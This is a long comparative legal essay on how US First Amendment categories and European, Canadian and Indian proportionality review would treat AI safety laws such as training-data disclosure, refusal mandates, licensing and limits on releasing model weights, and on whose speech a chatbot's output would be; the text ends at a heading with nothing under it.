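# Proportionality Review and US Categorical Speech Doctrine as Tests for AI Safety Law

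## The AI laws at stake and the two traditions of free speech review

AI safety laws control what AI models may output, when companies may release them and what their makers must publish. Companies and users can challenge many of these laws as limits on free speech, and one such challenge has already reached a US appeals court. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used in training. In its motion to block enforcement, xAI (2026), the developer of the chatbot Grok, argued that the statute violates the First Amendment, along with the constitutional guarantees of property and due process. A federal judge refused the motion in March 2026. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal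 their training data?*

A rule about dataset summaries can raise a free speech question even though it looks like ordinary consumer regulation. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that under US law, a government that compels a company to publish information about its products is regulating the company's speech. The First Amendment therefore applies, and the outcome can depend on how strictly the court reviews the law. AB 2013 is modest on its face, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the suit is worth following because the complaint previews broader constitutional arguments. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed a brief defending the statute on the ground that users need to know how AI systems work to make informed decisions as consumers and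 citizens (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

US judges follow a categorical doctrine. They first place the speech or the law in a category, which determines how strictly they review the law. Courts in Europe, India and most other constitutional democracies would instead approach the case through proportionality review, asking whether a limit on a right has a legitimate aim, helps achieve that aim, is necessary for it, and burdens the right no more than the aim justifies. Both kinds of court can face much the same duty, because the EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

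### Frontier models and model weights

Many of the laws in dispute apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Lawmakers identify these models in different ways. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill for models with the most advanced capabilities, and adds that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. California's SB 53, a disclosure statute, instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark that three federal agencies are to build, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

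A developer can calculate its total training compute before training begins, but it cannot check itself against a secret benchmark. This matters little while the order remains voluntary, but it would matter more in a binding law. Judges in speech cases treat uncertainty about a law's reach as a harm in itself, because people who cannot tell what a law prohibits tend to avoid lawful speech as well.

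A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model through an app or a programming interface, or put the weights online for anyone to download. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball lists these two options, hosted inference and open-weights release, as separate "distribution modes".

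A company that hosts its model can change the model's behaviour or switch it off on the day it receives an official order. After an open-weights release, other people have copies on their own machines and can retrain them to remove the model's refusals. A government that wants to keep dangerous weights out of circulation therefore has to act before release. If weights count as expression, blocking their release is a prior restraint (a rule or order that stops expression before it happens), which US courts view with more suspicion than almost any other limit on speech.

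### Five kinds of law

Output controls forbid or restrict particular content that a model produces. For example, the CHATBOT Act, a House bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, would bar companies from providing chatbot outputs that imply to a reasonable user a licence to practise certain professions, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Some states have already passed output controls. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) lists bans on deceptive chatbot interactions among recent measures in states such as California and New York. An output control lets the company decide how to prevent the forbidden output.

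Refusal mandates regulate the design of the model by obliging a developer to build it so that it declines certain requests. The nearest real example is in a package that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that AI companies must implement guardrails to prevent teen suicide and self-harm. A guardrail could also be a message that points the user to a crisis line, so this is not a pure refusal mandate. A stricter version, aimed at catastrophic risk, would oblige developers to train models to refuse requests for help in making a pathogen. The state can defend such a duty as product safety, like a rule about brakes. The obvious reply is that this product produces sentences, so a rule about its design is also a rule about which sentences people get to read.

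Licensing before release makes it unlawful to release a model until an authority approves it. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna has proposed certification of new models and a new federal agency. The June 2026 order, which is current federal policy, only asks companies for up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models and, as Tom's Hardware notes, creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that gave the government's standards agency, NIST, access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after public release. It also mentions bills that would require evaluation before deployment. A compulsory evaluation amounts to licensing only if the model must pass before the company may release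 it.

Disclosure duties require a developer to publish information or report it to officials. Examples are AB 2013, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The last two make frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce severe risks. US states have gone furthest with this kind of law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York statutes with a third from Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, both in US states and in other countries. The speech at issue is the company's own, since these laws do not regulate the model itself, and the complaint is compelled speech, meaning expression that the state requires.

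Limits on releasing a model leave release lawful by default but let the state stop or reverse it, or forbid one form of it, such as open weights. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the government block certain models it judges unsafe, and companies could contest its decisions in federal court. Nobody has published the text, and the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A House bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies, order a company to shut down a model already in use, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

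If officials do nothing, a licensing law keeps a model off the market, while a blocking power lets the company release it. To block the release, the government has to make a decision, with reasons that a court can examine. The practical effect of the two laws may still be similar for a company with a finished model.

Real statutes mix these kinds. The full title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting. Judges usually review each duty in such a law separately, so they can strike down one part and leave the rest in force.

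### The constitutional texts

| Text | The right | Limits written into the text | Courts that apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment, US Constitution | Congress "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech; the rule also binds the states | None | All US courts, with the Supreme Court as final authority |
| Article 10, European Convention on Human Rights | Freedom of expression, including freedom to receive and impart information | Limits need a basis in law and must be necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as national security, public safety, health or the rights of others | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg |
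| Articles 11 and 52(1), EU Charter | Freedom of expression, in nearly the same words (Article 11) | Limits need a basis in law, must respect the essence of the right, and must be proportionate and necessary for an EU objective of general interest or the rights of others (Article 52(1)) | The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and national courts when they apply EU law |
| Article 19(1)(a) and 19(2), Indian Constitution | Citizens' freedom of speech and expression (19(1)(a)) | "Reasonable restrictions" on listed grounds, among them the security of the State, public order, defamation and incitement to an offence (19(2)) | The High Courts and the Supreme Court |

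Of the four texts, only the First Amendment lacks a clause on permitted limits. Nobody on the US Supreme Court reads it as a ban on every law that touches speech, so the judges have had to work out the limits case by case, which produced the categories. But the texts alone don't settle the method. Of the three that permit limits, only Article 52(1) uses the word "proportionality". The Strasbourg judges derived the test from the phrase "necessary in a democratic society", and Indian judges derived theirs from "reasonable".

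A government defending an AI catastrophic-risk law before the European Court of Human Rights can cite public safety, which Article 10 lists as a ground for restricting speech. India's list does not include public safety, so its government would probably rely on the security of the State or public order. Article 10 also expressly allows states to license broadcasting, television and cinema enterprises, but has no similar provision for software. India's right to free speech belongs only to citizens, which is an obstacle for a foreign company in xAI's position, though not for Indian users of its model.

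### Coverage, content and the burden of proof

Lawyers distinguish coverage from protection, though people often use "protected speech" without separating the two. Coverage is whether a free speech guarantee applies to something at all. Protection is whether the guarantee, once it applies, defeats the law. Perjury and agreements between rivals to fix prices consist of words, yet US courts do not subject ordinary laws against them to free speech review. The guarantee plainly covers a newspaper report on wartime troop movements, but the government might still be able to stop it.

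It is unclear whether free speech protection covers AI outputs or model weights. Bassini (2025) argues in *Speech without a Speaker* that AI output can be speech even without a human speaker, in part because suspicion of government control over what people read is just as warranted when a machine wrote the text. Mei concludes that current US doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its documented harms, and sees this as a sign that the doctrine has become disconnected from its democratic purposes.

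Whether the free speech guarantee covers AI output matters more in the United States than elsewhere. A US judge who finds that it covers some output may then have to apply a test that the challenged law is very likely to fail, so a judge who thinks the law is sensible has a reason to deny coverage. A judge in Strasbourg or Delhi can accept that the guarantee applies and still uphold the law at the justification stage. This may help explain why, as Bassini observes, the debate about the coverage of AI speech has been mostly among US scholars.

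When the First Amendment applies, how strictly courts review a law depends largely on whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech because of what it says, while a content-neutral law applies whatever the message, as a limit on loudspeaker volume does. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government usually cannot show this. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that laws requiring a company to say something specific usually count as content-based too, because they dictate the content. The main way for disclosure laws to avoid strict scrutiny is to qualify as rules about commercial speech, which courts review more leniently.

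A ban on outputs that explain how to make a nerve agent is content-based on its face. A rule that every model above a certain size must pass a security test is harder to classify. The government would argue that the rule applies whatever the model writes. A developer could respond that if the testers are looking for dangerous answers, the content of those answers determines whether the model can be released. This classification matters less in proportionality review. European judges apply the same test whatever kind of speech a law restricts, but they consider the kind of speech when they weigh the law, and they protect political speech most closely.

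The traditions differ less on the burden of proof. In Strasbourg, the applicant must show an interference with expression, and the government must then justify it. Indian courts follow roughly the same order, although they also start by presuming that statutes are constitutional. In the US, the government bears the burden under both strict and intermediate scrutiny.

Timing can shift that burden in practice, as it did in xAI's case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the ruling, in which Judge Jesus Bernal wrote that California must establish that AB 2013 directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. But xAI was asking for an order before trial, so it had to show that it would probably win. Bernal found only "a distinct possibility" of success because the record was too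 thin. When evidence is missing, whoever carries the burden loses, which is a minor matter for dataset summaries but could decide a challenge to a law against a catastrophe that has never happened.

Comparing the two traditions raises three questions: which of these laws would survive in each, what protection people lose when judges weigh a law instead of sorting it into a category, and which method suits AI. Proportionality review seems easier for a safety law to pass, but judges who weigh each law on its facts can also defer to a government that exaggerates a danger, which fixed rules are partly meant to prevent. Scholars who agree about the risks of frontier models can still disagree about the method, because they differ on whether legislators or judges are more likely to misjudge an uncertain danger.

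## How a US court and a proportionality court test a limit on speech

A US judge in a free speech case first asks whether the law regulates speech, then whether that speech falls into a category that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, and, if it doesn't, whether the law is content-based. The answers determine the level of scrutiny, and the judge then decides whether the law passes. G.S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this process has become almost a flow chart, and that both sides fight hard over whether a law regulates speech at all. Proportionality review also has steps, but the most open-ended one comes last, after the judge has looked at what the law does and what else might have worked.

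### The US sequence

Governments usually begin by arguing that a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. In the classic example, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card because Congress could protect the cards as administrative documents, whatever message the burning conveyed. The test for such laws remains unsettled. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the Court has sometimes used intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational-basis review, the weakest in US constitutional law. Under rational-basis review, a law stands if a legislature could conceivably have had a rational reason to pass it.

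If the law does regulate speech, the government can still win easily by showing that the speech belongs to an unprotected category, because then only rational-basis review applies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Stevens* (2010) gives the standard list:

- obscenity (patently offensive sexual material without serious value)
- defamation
- fraud
- incitement (advocacy that aims at imminent lawbreaking and is likely to produce it)
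- speech integral to criminal conduct, such as the words by which conspirators agree on a crime

The Court places child pornography in the last group because the market for it is part of the abuse. Other decisions add true threats and "fighting words", meaning face-to-face insults likely to start a fight. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), where a man had lied about winning a medal, a plurality repeated that content-based limits are presumptively invalid outside such historic categories. The plurality also listed speech that presents a grave and imminent threat, but warned that a restriction on this ground is very hard to sustain.

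*Stevens* matters mainly because the government asked for a new category of unprotected speech and lost. Robert Stevens sold videos of dogfights, and a federal statute made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. The government proposed that judges decide whether a kind of speech deserves protection by weighing its value against its harm to society. Chief Justice Roberts called this "startling and dangerous". He wrote that the American people did that weighing when they adopted the First Amendment, and that judges may not redo it just because they think some speech isn't worth protecting. He allowed that some kinds of speech may always have lacked protection without a court having said so. But the government would need to show a tradition of restricting the speech, and here it could show only a tradition of punishing cruelty itself. The Court struck down the statute,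 which also covered ordinary hunting videos.

A government that wants to add dangerous AI outputs to the list of unprotected categories of speech must therefore show that such speech has historically been unprotected. Evidence of how dangerous the outputs are does not help at this stage.

If speech falls outside the categories, the judge asks whether the law regulates it by content. In the leading case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a small church that advertised its Sunday services on roadside signs challenged an Arizona town's rules, which allowed larger signs for political messages than for directions to an event. The town had no apparent grudge against the church, but the Court held that motive made no difference. A law that draws lines by topic is content-based on its face and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. A law that defines speech by its function or purpose can also be content-based,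 although the Court made clear in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that not every such law is. Justice Breyer agreed that Gilbert should lose but, as Hans recalls, objected to "a mechanical use of categories". Ordinary regulation often distinguishes by topic, and Breyer did not think judges should presume all of it invalid.

### One Texas law at three levels of scrutiny

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) illustrates how much the level of scrutiny matters, because three courts reviewed the same law at three different levels. Texas requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults, unlike children, have a right to see at least some of this material.

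| Level of scrutiny | When it applies | What it takes for the law to survive | Court that applied it to the Texas law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Content-based limits on protected speech | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means of achieving it | Federal district court | Blocked |
| Intermediate | Content-neutral limits, and incidental burdens on protected speech | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and not substantially more burden than necessary | Supreme Court | Upheld |
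| Rational basis | Limits on unprotected speech only | Any conceivable rational reason | Fifth Circuit court of appeals | Upheld |

The courts all accepted that Texas had good reason to protect children. The district judge blocked the law because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software, which would burden adults less. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices of the Supreme Court, found that this alternative made no difference because a state under intermediate scrutiny need not choose the least restrictive option, even if filters worked equally well or better.

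Thomas chose the level of scrutiny partly by considering the consequences. By his count, the Supreme Court has only once applied strict scrutiny to a law in a free speech case and upheld it, and that law banned material support for foreign terrorist groups. He reasoned that applying strict scrutiny to the Texas law would therefore have cast doubt on ID checks in shops, which nobody seriously disputes. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought he was reasoning backwards from the result he wanted. She considered the Texas law plainly content-based, and thought it might even have survived strict scrutiny, which is "highly rigorous but not fatal", if Texas really had no better option. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also criticizes the ruling. Cato, a libertarian think tank that had filed a brief against the law, finds it hard to reconcile earlier cases with the idea that a burden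 on speech can face a lower tier of scrutiny than a ban.

Thomas and Kagan's disagreement about strict scrutiny matters beyond pornography. If Kagan is right, a carefully drafted law aimed at content can survive strict scrutiny on good evidence, and the choice of scrutiny level matters less. The majority holds that strict scrutiny works only if almost no law survives it, which makes it more tempting to classify a sensible law as something other than content-based.

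The choice can also go against the government. Colorado banned conversion therapy for minors, and a counsellor who only talked with her clients sued. The Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts that the lower courts treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct and upheld it under minimal scrutiny. In March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that the ban regulated her speech by viewpoint. It sent the case back for strict scrutiny and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

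### Proportionality step by step

Proportionality review grew out of 19th-century German administrative law, and Germany's Constitutional Court turned it into a test for limits on rights. Stone (2026), in *Schauer's Free Speech Comparativism*, sets out the three-stage version that Canada's Supreme Court adopted in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). The full test has five steps, counting the conditions that a government must meet first.

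1. **Provided by law.** The limit needs a legal basis that people can find, and that is clear enough for them to foresee what it requires. If a minister merely telephones a company and tells it to remove a feature, the limit fails here, however good the minister's reasons.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The government must pursue an aim that the constitution allows. Few laws fail at this point.
3. **Suitability.** The limit must help to achieve the aim. It does not have to solve the whole problem. Canadian judges call this rational connection.
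4. **Necessity.** There must be no alternative that would achieve the aim equally well at less cost to the right. The words "equally well" do a lot of work, because a milder rule that is also less effective does not show that the law was unnecessary. The Canadian name is minimal impairment.
5. **Balancing in the strict sense.** Even when no milder rule would do, judges ask whether the gain justifies the loss to the right. The legal theorist Robert Alexy has proposed a formula for this comparison, but judges mostly make it in words.

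The suitability and necessity steps of proportionality resemble strict scrutiny because judges compare a law's means with its ends in both. Stone explains that strict scrutiny is more rigid and reduces, perhaps removes, a judge's ability to balance in the individual case. Under strict scrutiny, a judge who finds a compelling interest and no less restrictive option upholds the law. Under proportionality, the judge must still decide whether the law achieves enough to justify the limit on speech, and can strike it down if it doesn't.

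Courts that share the test apply it differently. Canadian judges do much of their analysis at the minimal impairment step, where they compare the law in detail with possible alternatives. German judges more often decide at the balancing step, as Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, has pointed out. Canadian judges also examine limits on political expression more closely than limits on hate speech, which they regard as having low value. Limits on low-value speech are easier to justify, but the government must still show that its law passes every step, whereas in the US a finding that the speech falls into an unprotected category would nearly end the case.

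### The essence of a right and the Strasbourg test

The essence clause in Article 52(1) of the EU Charter limits balancing, because no aim can justify a law that takes away the essence of a right. The EU Court of Justice seldom finds that a law has gone this far. It did so in *Schrems* (2015), where it held that giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, it had found that a directive on storing everyone's call and location records left that essence intact, because the records did not reveal what people had said, but struck the directive down as disproportionate. In 2022, the Court held that the EU's copyright rules for upload platforms respect the essence of free expression, since they do not allow platforms to block lawful uploads. The Court has not defined the essence of free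 expression in general terms, so it is hard to predict which laws would violate it.

To decide whether a limit is "necessary in a democratic society", Strasbourg judges ask whether it meets a "pressing social need", whether it is proportionate to its aim, and whether the government's reasons are relevant and sufficient. They usually assess these questions together, not in the separate stages that German courts use. They also leave national authorities some room, called the margin of appreciation, to judge the need for a limit. This margin is narrow for political speech and wider for commercial matters. It reflects the court's position as an international body reviewing the laws of 46 countries.

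German and Strasbourg law differ in practice at the necessity step. In German law, a limit fails if a milder alternative would be equally effective. In Strasbourg, such an alternative counts against the government but may not decide the case. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Strasbourg court upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. For the majority, the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether it could have chosen a less restrictive rule. The EU Court of Justice is closer to the German model because it names suitability and necessity as distinct requirements, though it does not always treat balancing as a separate step. Where a Charter right matches a Convention right, as free expression does, Article 52(3) of the Charter also requires the EU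 court to protect that right at least as strongly as Strasbourg does.

### A rule on exploit code

Suppose a legislature requires any company that hosts a chatbot to withhold working exploit code for unpatched software flaws from users whose identity it has not verified. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, for example to read private files. A flaw is unpatched until the software's maker issues a fix. Criminals use exploits to break into systems, while security staff and researchers use them to prove that a flaw is real or to check whether their own machines are exposed. Suppose too that the judges accept that the code a chatbot produces is speech, which is contested in the US.

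A US judge would look for an unprotected category and probably not find one that fits. If a user requests code to break into a particular company, that code might be speech integral to criminal conduct. But the rule covers every unverified user, including a student or a system administrator with no criminal plans. The government would also struggle to show the long tradition that *Stevens* requires, since software exploits are only a few decades old.

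The outcome then depends on the level of scrutiny. The challengers would say that the rule singles out speech by its subject, because the rule still lets the chatbot write an anonymous user a poem or a tax calculator. The government could reply that the rule concerns what the code does when someone runs it, not what a reader learns from it, so any burden on speech is incidental. Or it could rely on *Paxton* and argue that the rule is only an identity check, since verified users still get the code.

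The *Paxton* reply looks weak. The Supreme Court majority accepted in a footnote that burdens on fully protected speech face the same scrutiny as bans. Texas avoided strict scrutiny because children have no right to the material, and US law doesn't recognise a comparable group of adults without a right to read exploit code. The argument about what the code does is stronger, but its success depends on how far judges will separate a program's function from its content.

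The rule probably fails strict scrutiny. Protecting hospitals and banks from intruders is a compelling interest, but the challengers can point to milder options. The state could cover only the most severe flaws, require companies to watch for suspicious accounts, or prosecute break-ins more vigorously. The rule also leaves out models that people run on their own machines, which makes it harder to defend as necessary. The rule probably survives intermediate scrutiny, at least as the Court applied it in *Paxton*, because criminals would get exploits more easily without it and verified users keep their access. The milder options carry little weight under that test.

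A proportionality court would start with the rule's wording and would not have to settle whether the rule is about content or function. "Unpatched" needs a definition because a fix may exist that most people have not installed, and "working" needs one because a researcher's demonstration may crash a program without letting anyone in. Preventing crime is a legitimate aim, and the rule is suitable if it makes attacks somewhat harder, even though determined attackers will find other tools. At the necessity step, the judges would ask whether each of the challengers' alternatives protects people equally well. Prosecution comes after the damage, and monitoring may miss a user who asks only once. Covering only severe flaws is the most promising alternative, but attackers sometimes combine several minor ones. The rule would probably pass, perhaps in a narrower form.

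This court's hard choice comes at the balancing step, where it must weigh the attacks that the rule prevents, which nobody can count, against the loss to people who defend systems. That loss depends on how long verification takes, whether a hobbyist or a foreign researcher can get it, who keeps the identity records, and whether the company has to release the code once a fix is out. The same judges could uphold the rule if verification takes five minutes and strike it down if only employees of licensed security firms qualify. The essence of the right is probably safe in either case, because anyone may still read and write about the flaw. Strasbourg judges would consider many of the same questions in a single assessment, and they might allow the state a wide margin of appreciation because exploit code is far removed from political debate.

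The US judge makes the hard choice much earlier than a proportionality court does, when deciding what kind of law this is, and evidence about attacks has little bearing on that decision. The resulting ruling is more useful to others. If a US court held that exploit code is fully protected speech, every legislature and developer could roughly predict how courts would treat other limits on it, whereas they could infer much less about the next verification scheme from a ruling that one scheme is proportionate.

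### How far the contrast holds

Some scholars think this picture of US law is out of date. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, argues that judges used to apply intermediate scrutiny as a formality but now often use it as a form of proportionality review, asking for evidence, measuring the burden on speech and seriously considering narrower options. The main Supreme Court example is *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which struck down a 35-foot buffer zone around abortion clinics because Massachusetts had not seriously tried less intrusive tools, such as injunctions against particular people. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court rejected California's rule that charities report their donors to the state, which had made little use of the information. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), it measured the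 burden of a law that shut registered sex offenders out of major social media platforms. Valeska also relies on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), about compulsory notices in crisis-pregnancy centres, and *Janus* (2018), about compulsory union fees. In both cases, the justices pointed to alternatives that would have burdened speech less.

Valeska also found that challengers won 40 per cent of 434 federal appeals decided under intermediate scrutiny between 2006 and 2025, compared with about 27 per cent in Ashutosh Bhagwat's earlier study of 1983 to 2005. In Valeska's sample, challengers won most often against limits on commercial speech (55 per cent) and less often against content-neutral laws (35 per cent).

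These figures support the thesis only loosely. Within the newer period, the success rate fell from 43 per cent in the first decade to 36 per cent in the second, although *McCullen* should have made judges stricter by then. Valeska suggests that governments have learned to draft narrower laws and gather better evidence. That may be right, but the same numbers would also fit if judges had become more lenient again, and Valeska accepts that win rates cannot separate a change in method from a change in the mix of cases. The opinions are better evidence. In *McCraw v. City of Oklahoma City* (2020), for example, an appeals court rejected a ban on standing on many road medians because the city had given no examples of pedestrians hurt there and had not explained why it couldn't close only the most dangerous medians.

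If judges treated the exploit-code rule this way, the government would have to show that anonymous chatbot users carry out attacks with such code, and explain why monitoring accounts would not be enough. The result would be much closer to the European one. But Valeska regards *Paxton* and *TikTok v. Garland*, from the same year, as a return to deference, and wants courts to prevent this by adopting four fixed steps: interest, proof, burden and alternatives. Even these lack a separate final step at which a judge can reject a law for restricting speech too much, even if the law is effective and has no workable alternative. They also would not change how courts review a content-based law that faces strict scrutiny.

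Hans goes further and wants the Court to adopt balancing openly, arguing that the justices already present discretionary choices as applications of rules. In *Paxton*, for example, they distinguished a burden from a ban, although an earlier decision had said that the distinction does not affect the level of scrutiny.

European law has some rules that judges do not weigh against other interests. One protects the essence of a right. Another, Article 17 of the European Convention, denies protection to people who use their rights to destroy the rights of others. The Strasbourg court has relied on it to dismiss claims by Holocaust deniers without balancing, much as a US court would dismiss a claim about an unprotected category of speech. Germany's constitution says there shall be no censorship, and the Constitutional Court reads this as an absolute ban on requiring official approval before publication.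 The constitution also says that limits on free expression must normally come from "general laws", meaning laws that do not target a particular opinion. This rule resembles US courts' suspicion of content-based laws, although in 2009 the Constitutional Court made an exception to it for a statute against glorifying Nazi rule.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Canada's Supreme Court experimented with a more categorical form of proportionality. It began to develop different versions of the *Oakes* test for different fields, reviewing criminal law more closely and deferring more on labour relations and commercial regulation. By 1998 it was again insisting that context should guide every application of the test. Stone finds that neither Canada nor the United States has since moved far towards the other's method.

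## Whether AI output is protected speech, and whose right it is

The exploit-code example rests on the assumption that a chatbot's output is speech. US courts have not settled whether it is, partly because it is unclear whose speech it would be. The right could belong to the model, its developer, the user who writes the prompt or the person who reads the answer.

Hardly anyone claims that an AI model itself has a right to free speech. In 1983, a federal appeals court said it would not hear a free speech claim for Blackie, a talking cat, because a cat is not a person. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) cites the case in arguing that the First Amendment does not cover chatbot output. Those who think it does agree that the machine has no rights of its own. At a panel for congressional staff, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that robots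 have no First Amendment rights, but argued that their users do (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026).

### The developer as editor

Developers have a better claim, based on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms remove, rank and label posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. A majority also gave guidance on the merits, saying that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to order them, even though other people wrote the posts. The Court had earlier said much the same about newspaper editors and parade organisers.

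*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots, arguing that an AI company acts as an editor when it selects training data, sets objectives for later training and decides what the model should refuse to do. Corbin Barthold wrote the paper for the think tank TechFreedom and now works for NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case. The paper's best example is Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024. Critics blamed Google for the slant and Google changed the system, which would make little sense if the images expressed nobody's choices. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes a related argument about models themselves, pointing out that one trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC.

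Justice Barrett joined the *Moody* majority but doubted that there is a human choice behind every algorithm. One of her examples was a feed that shows users whatever the algorithm predicts they will like. In another, a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts, and a language model decides which posts those are. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice, but left the question open. The majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

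Her doubt applies more strongly to a chatbot, because the developer sets general tendencies and the model generates each sentence. Atkinson and colleagues add that developers do not want the output attributed to them, and that Google, for instance, tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and that the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade let almost anyone march. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court still protected the organisers' decision to exclude a gay group.

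The parade comparison works best for what a developer trains a model to refuse. It is less convincing when a user asks for a summary of a lease, because it is hard to find a message from the developer in the summary. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) took this middle position at the NetCaucus panel, saying that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it isn't, so judges will have to assess each part separately.

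### The user who writes the prompt

A user who asks a chatbot to find rhymes for a satirical song is also speaking, with the chatbot as a tool. At the panel, Barthold compared limits on such tools to the tax on newspapers' ink and paper that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Atkinson and colleagues object that a tool does not gain constitutional protection just because people can speak with it. They write that a sculptor might carve an impressive sculpture with a machine gun but has no free speech right to own the gun. They accept that the First Amendment protects what users later do with the output, such as publishing it.

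These two examples differ in what the state is targeting. Legislators restrict machine guns for reasons unrelated to the art people make with them, whereas the ink tax fell only on the press. A law against chatbots that help people mock politicians would be much more like the tax. But the user's right to speak gives little protection to someone who only asks a question and reads the answer.

### The listener

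That person has to rely on listener rights, the right of readers and users to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. The best-known defence of coverage, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, relies heavily on this right. As Bassini notes, they think this right is enough for AI output to count as speech, whether or not AI companies have rights of their own.

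Three Supreme Court decisions provide most of the support:

- ***Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965).** A federal law let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who wanted a copy of the *Peking Review*, sued and won. The Court relied on the addressee's rights and did not ask whether the Chinese publisher had any.
- ***Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).** Officers searching a suspected bookmaker's home found obscene films. Obscenity is an unprotected category, but the Court held that Georgia could not punish Robert Stanley for having the films at home.
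- ***Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976).** Virginia stopped pharmacists from advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Consumers brought the challenge, and the Court held that they had a right to the information.

*Lamont* is the most useful of the three for AI. An American who wants to use a Chinese model is in much the same position as Lamont, whatever rights the Chinese developer has. *Stanley* is weaker support because, as Barthold concedes, it also rests on privacy in the home. Two years later, the Court refused to extend it to people who distribute obscene material, so *Stanley* helps a user at home more than the company that supplies the chatbot.

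All three cases also involved human speakers. People wrote the *Peking Review* and made the films, and the pharmacists had prices to advertise. In the Virginia case, the Court wrote that "freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker". The decisions therefore show that listeners can have rights when the speaker has none or stays out of court, but not that they have rights when there is no speaker.

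Barthold thinks the gap doesn't matter, because a text affects its reader in the same way wherever it came from. Bassini quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who similarly argues that, from a reader's perspective, censoring a political novel written by an algorithm is as bad as censoring one written by Tolstoy. Atkinson and colleagues counter that a city can remove a rock from a park without violating anyone's right to receive the rock's message, even if a visitor finds its shape profound.

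The rock is a fair answer to the claim that anything meaningful to an audience is speech, but a poor one to Kaminski. A city that clears away a rock is not trying to keep an idea from anyone, while a government that censors a novel is. Kaminski, Toni Massaro and Helen Norton have proposed that judges ask whether the government means to target speech, instead of whether an activity is speech. That test would identify a ban on chatbot criticism of the president as targeting speech. It would help less with a safety law, because a legislature that bans instructions for making a nerve agent also wants to keep information from people, though for a much better reason.

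### Whether speech needs someone who means it

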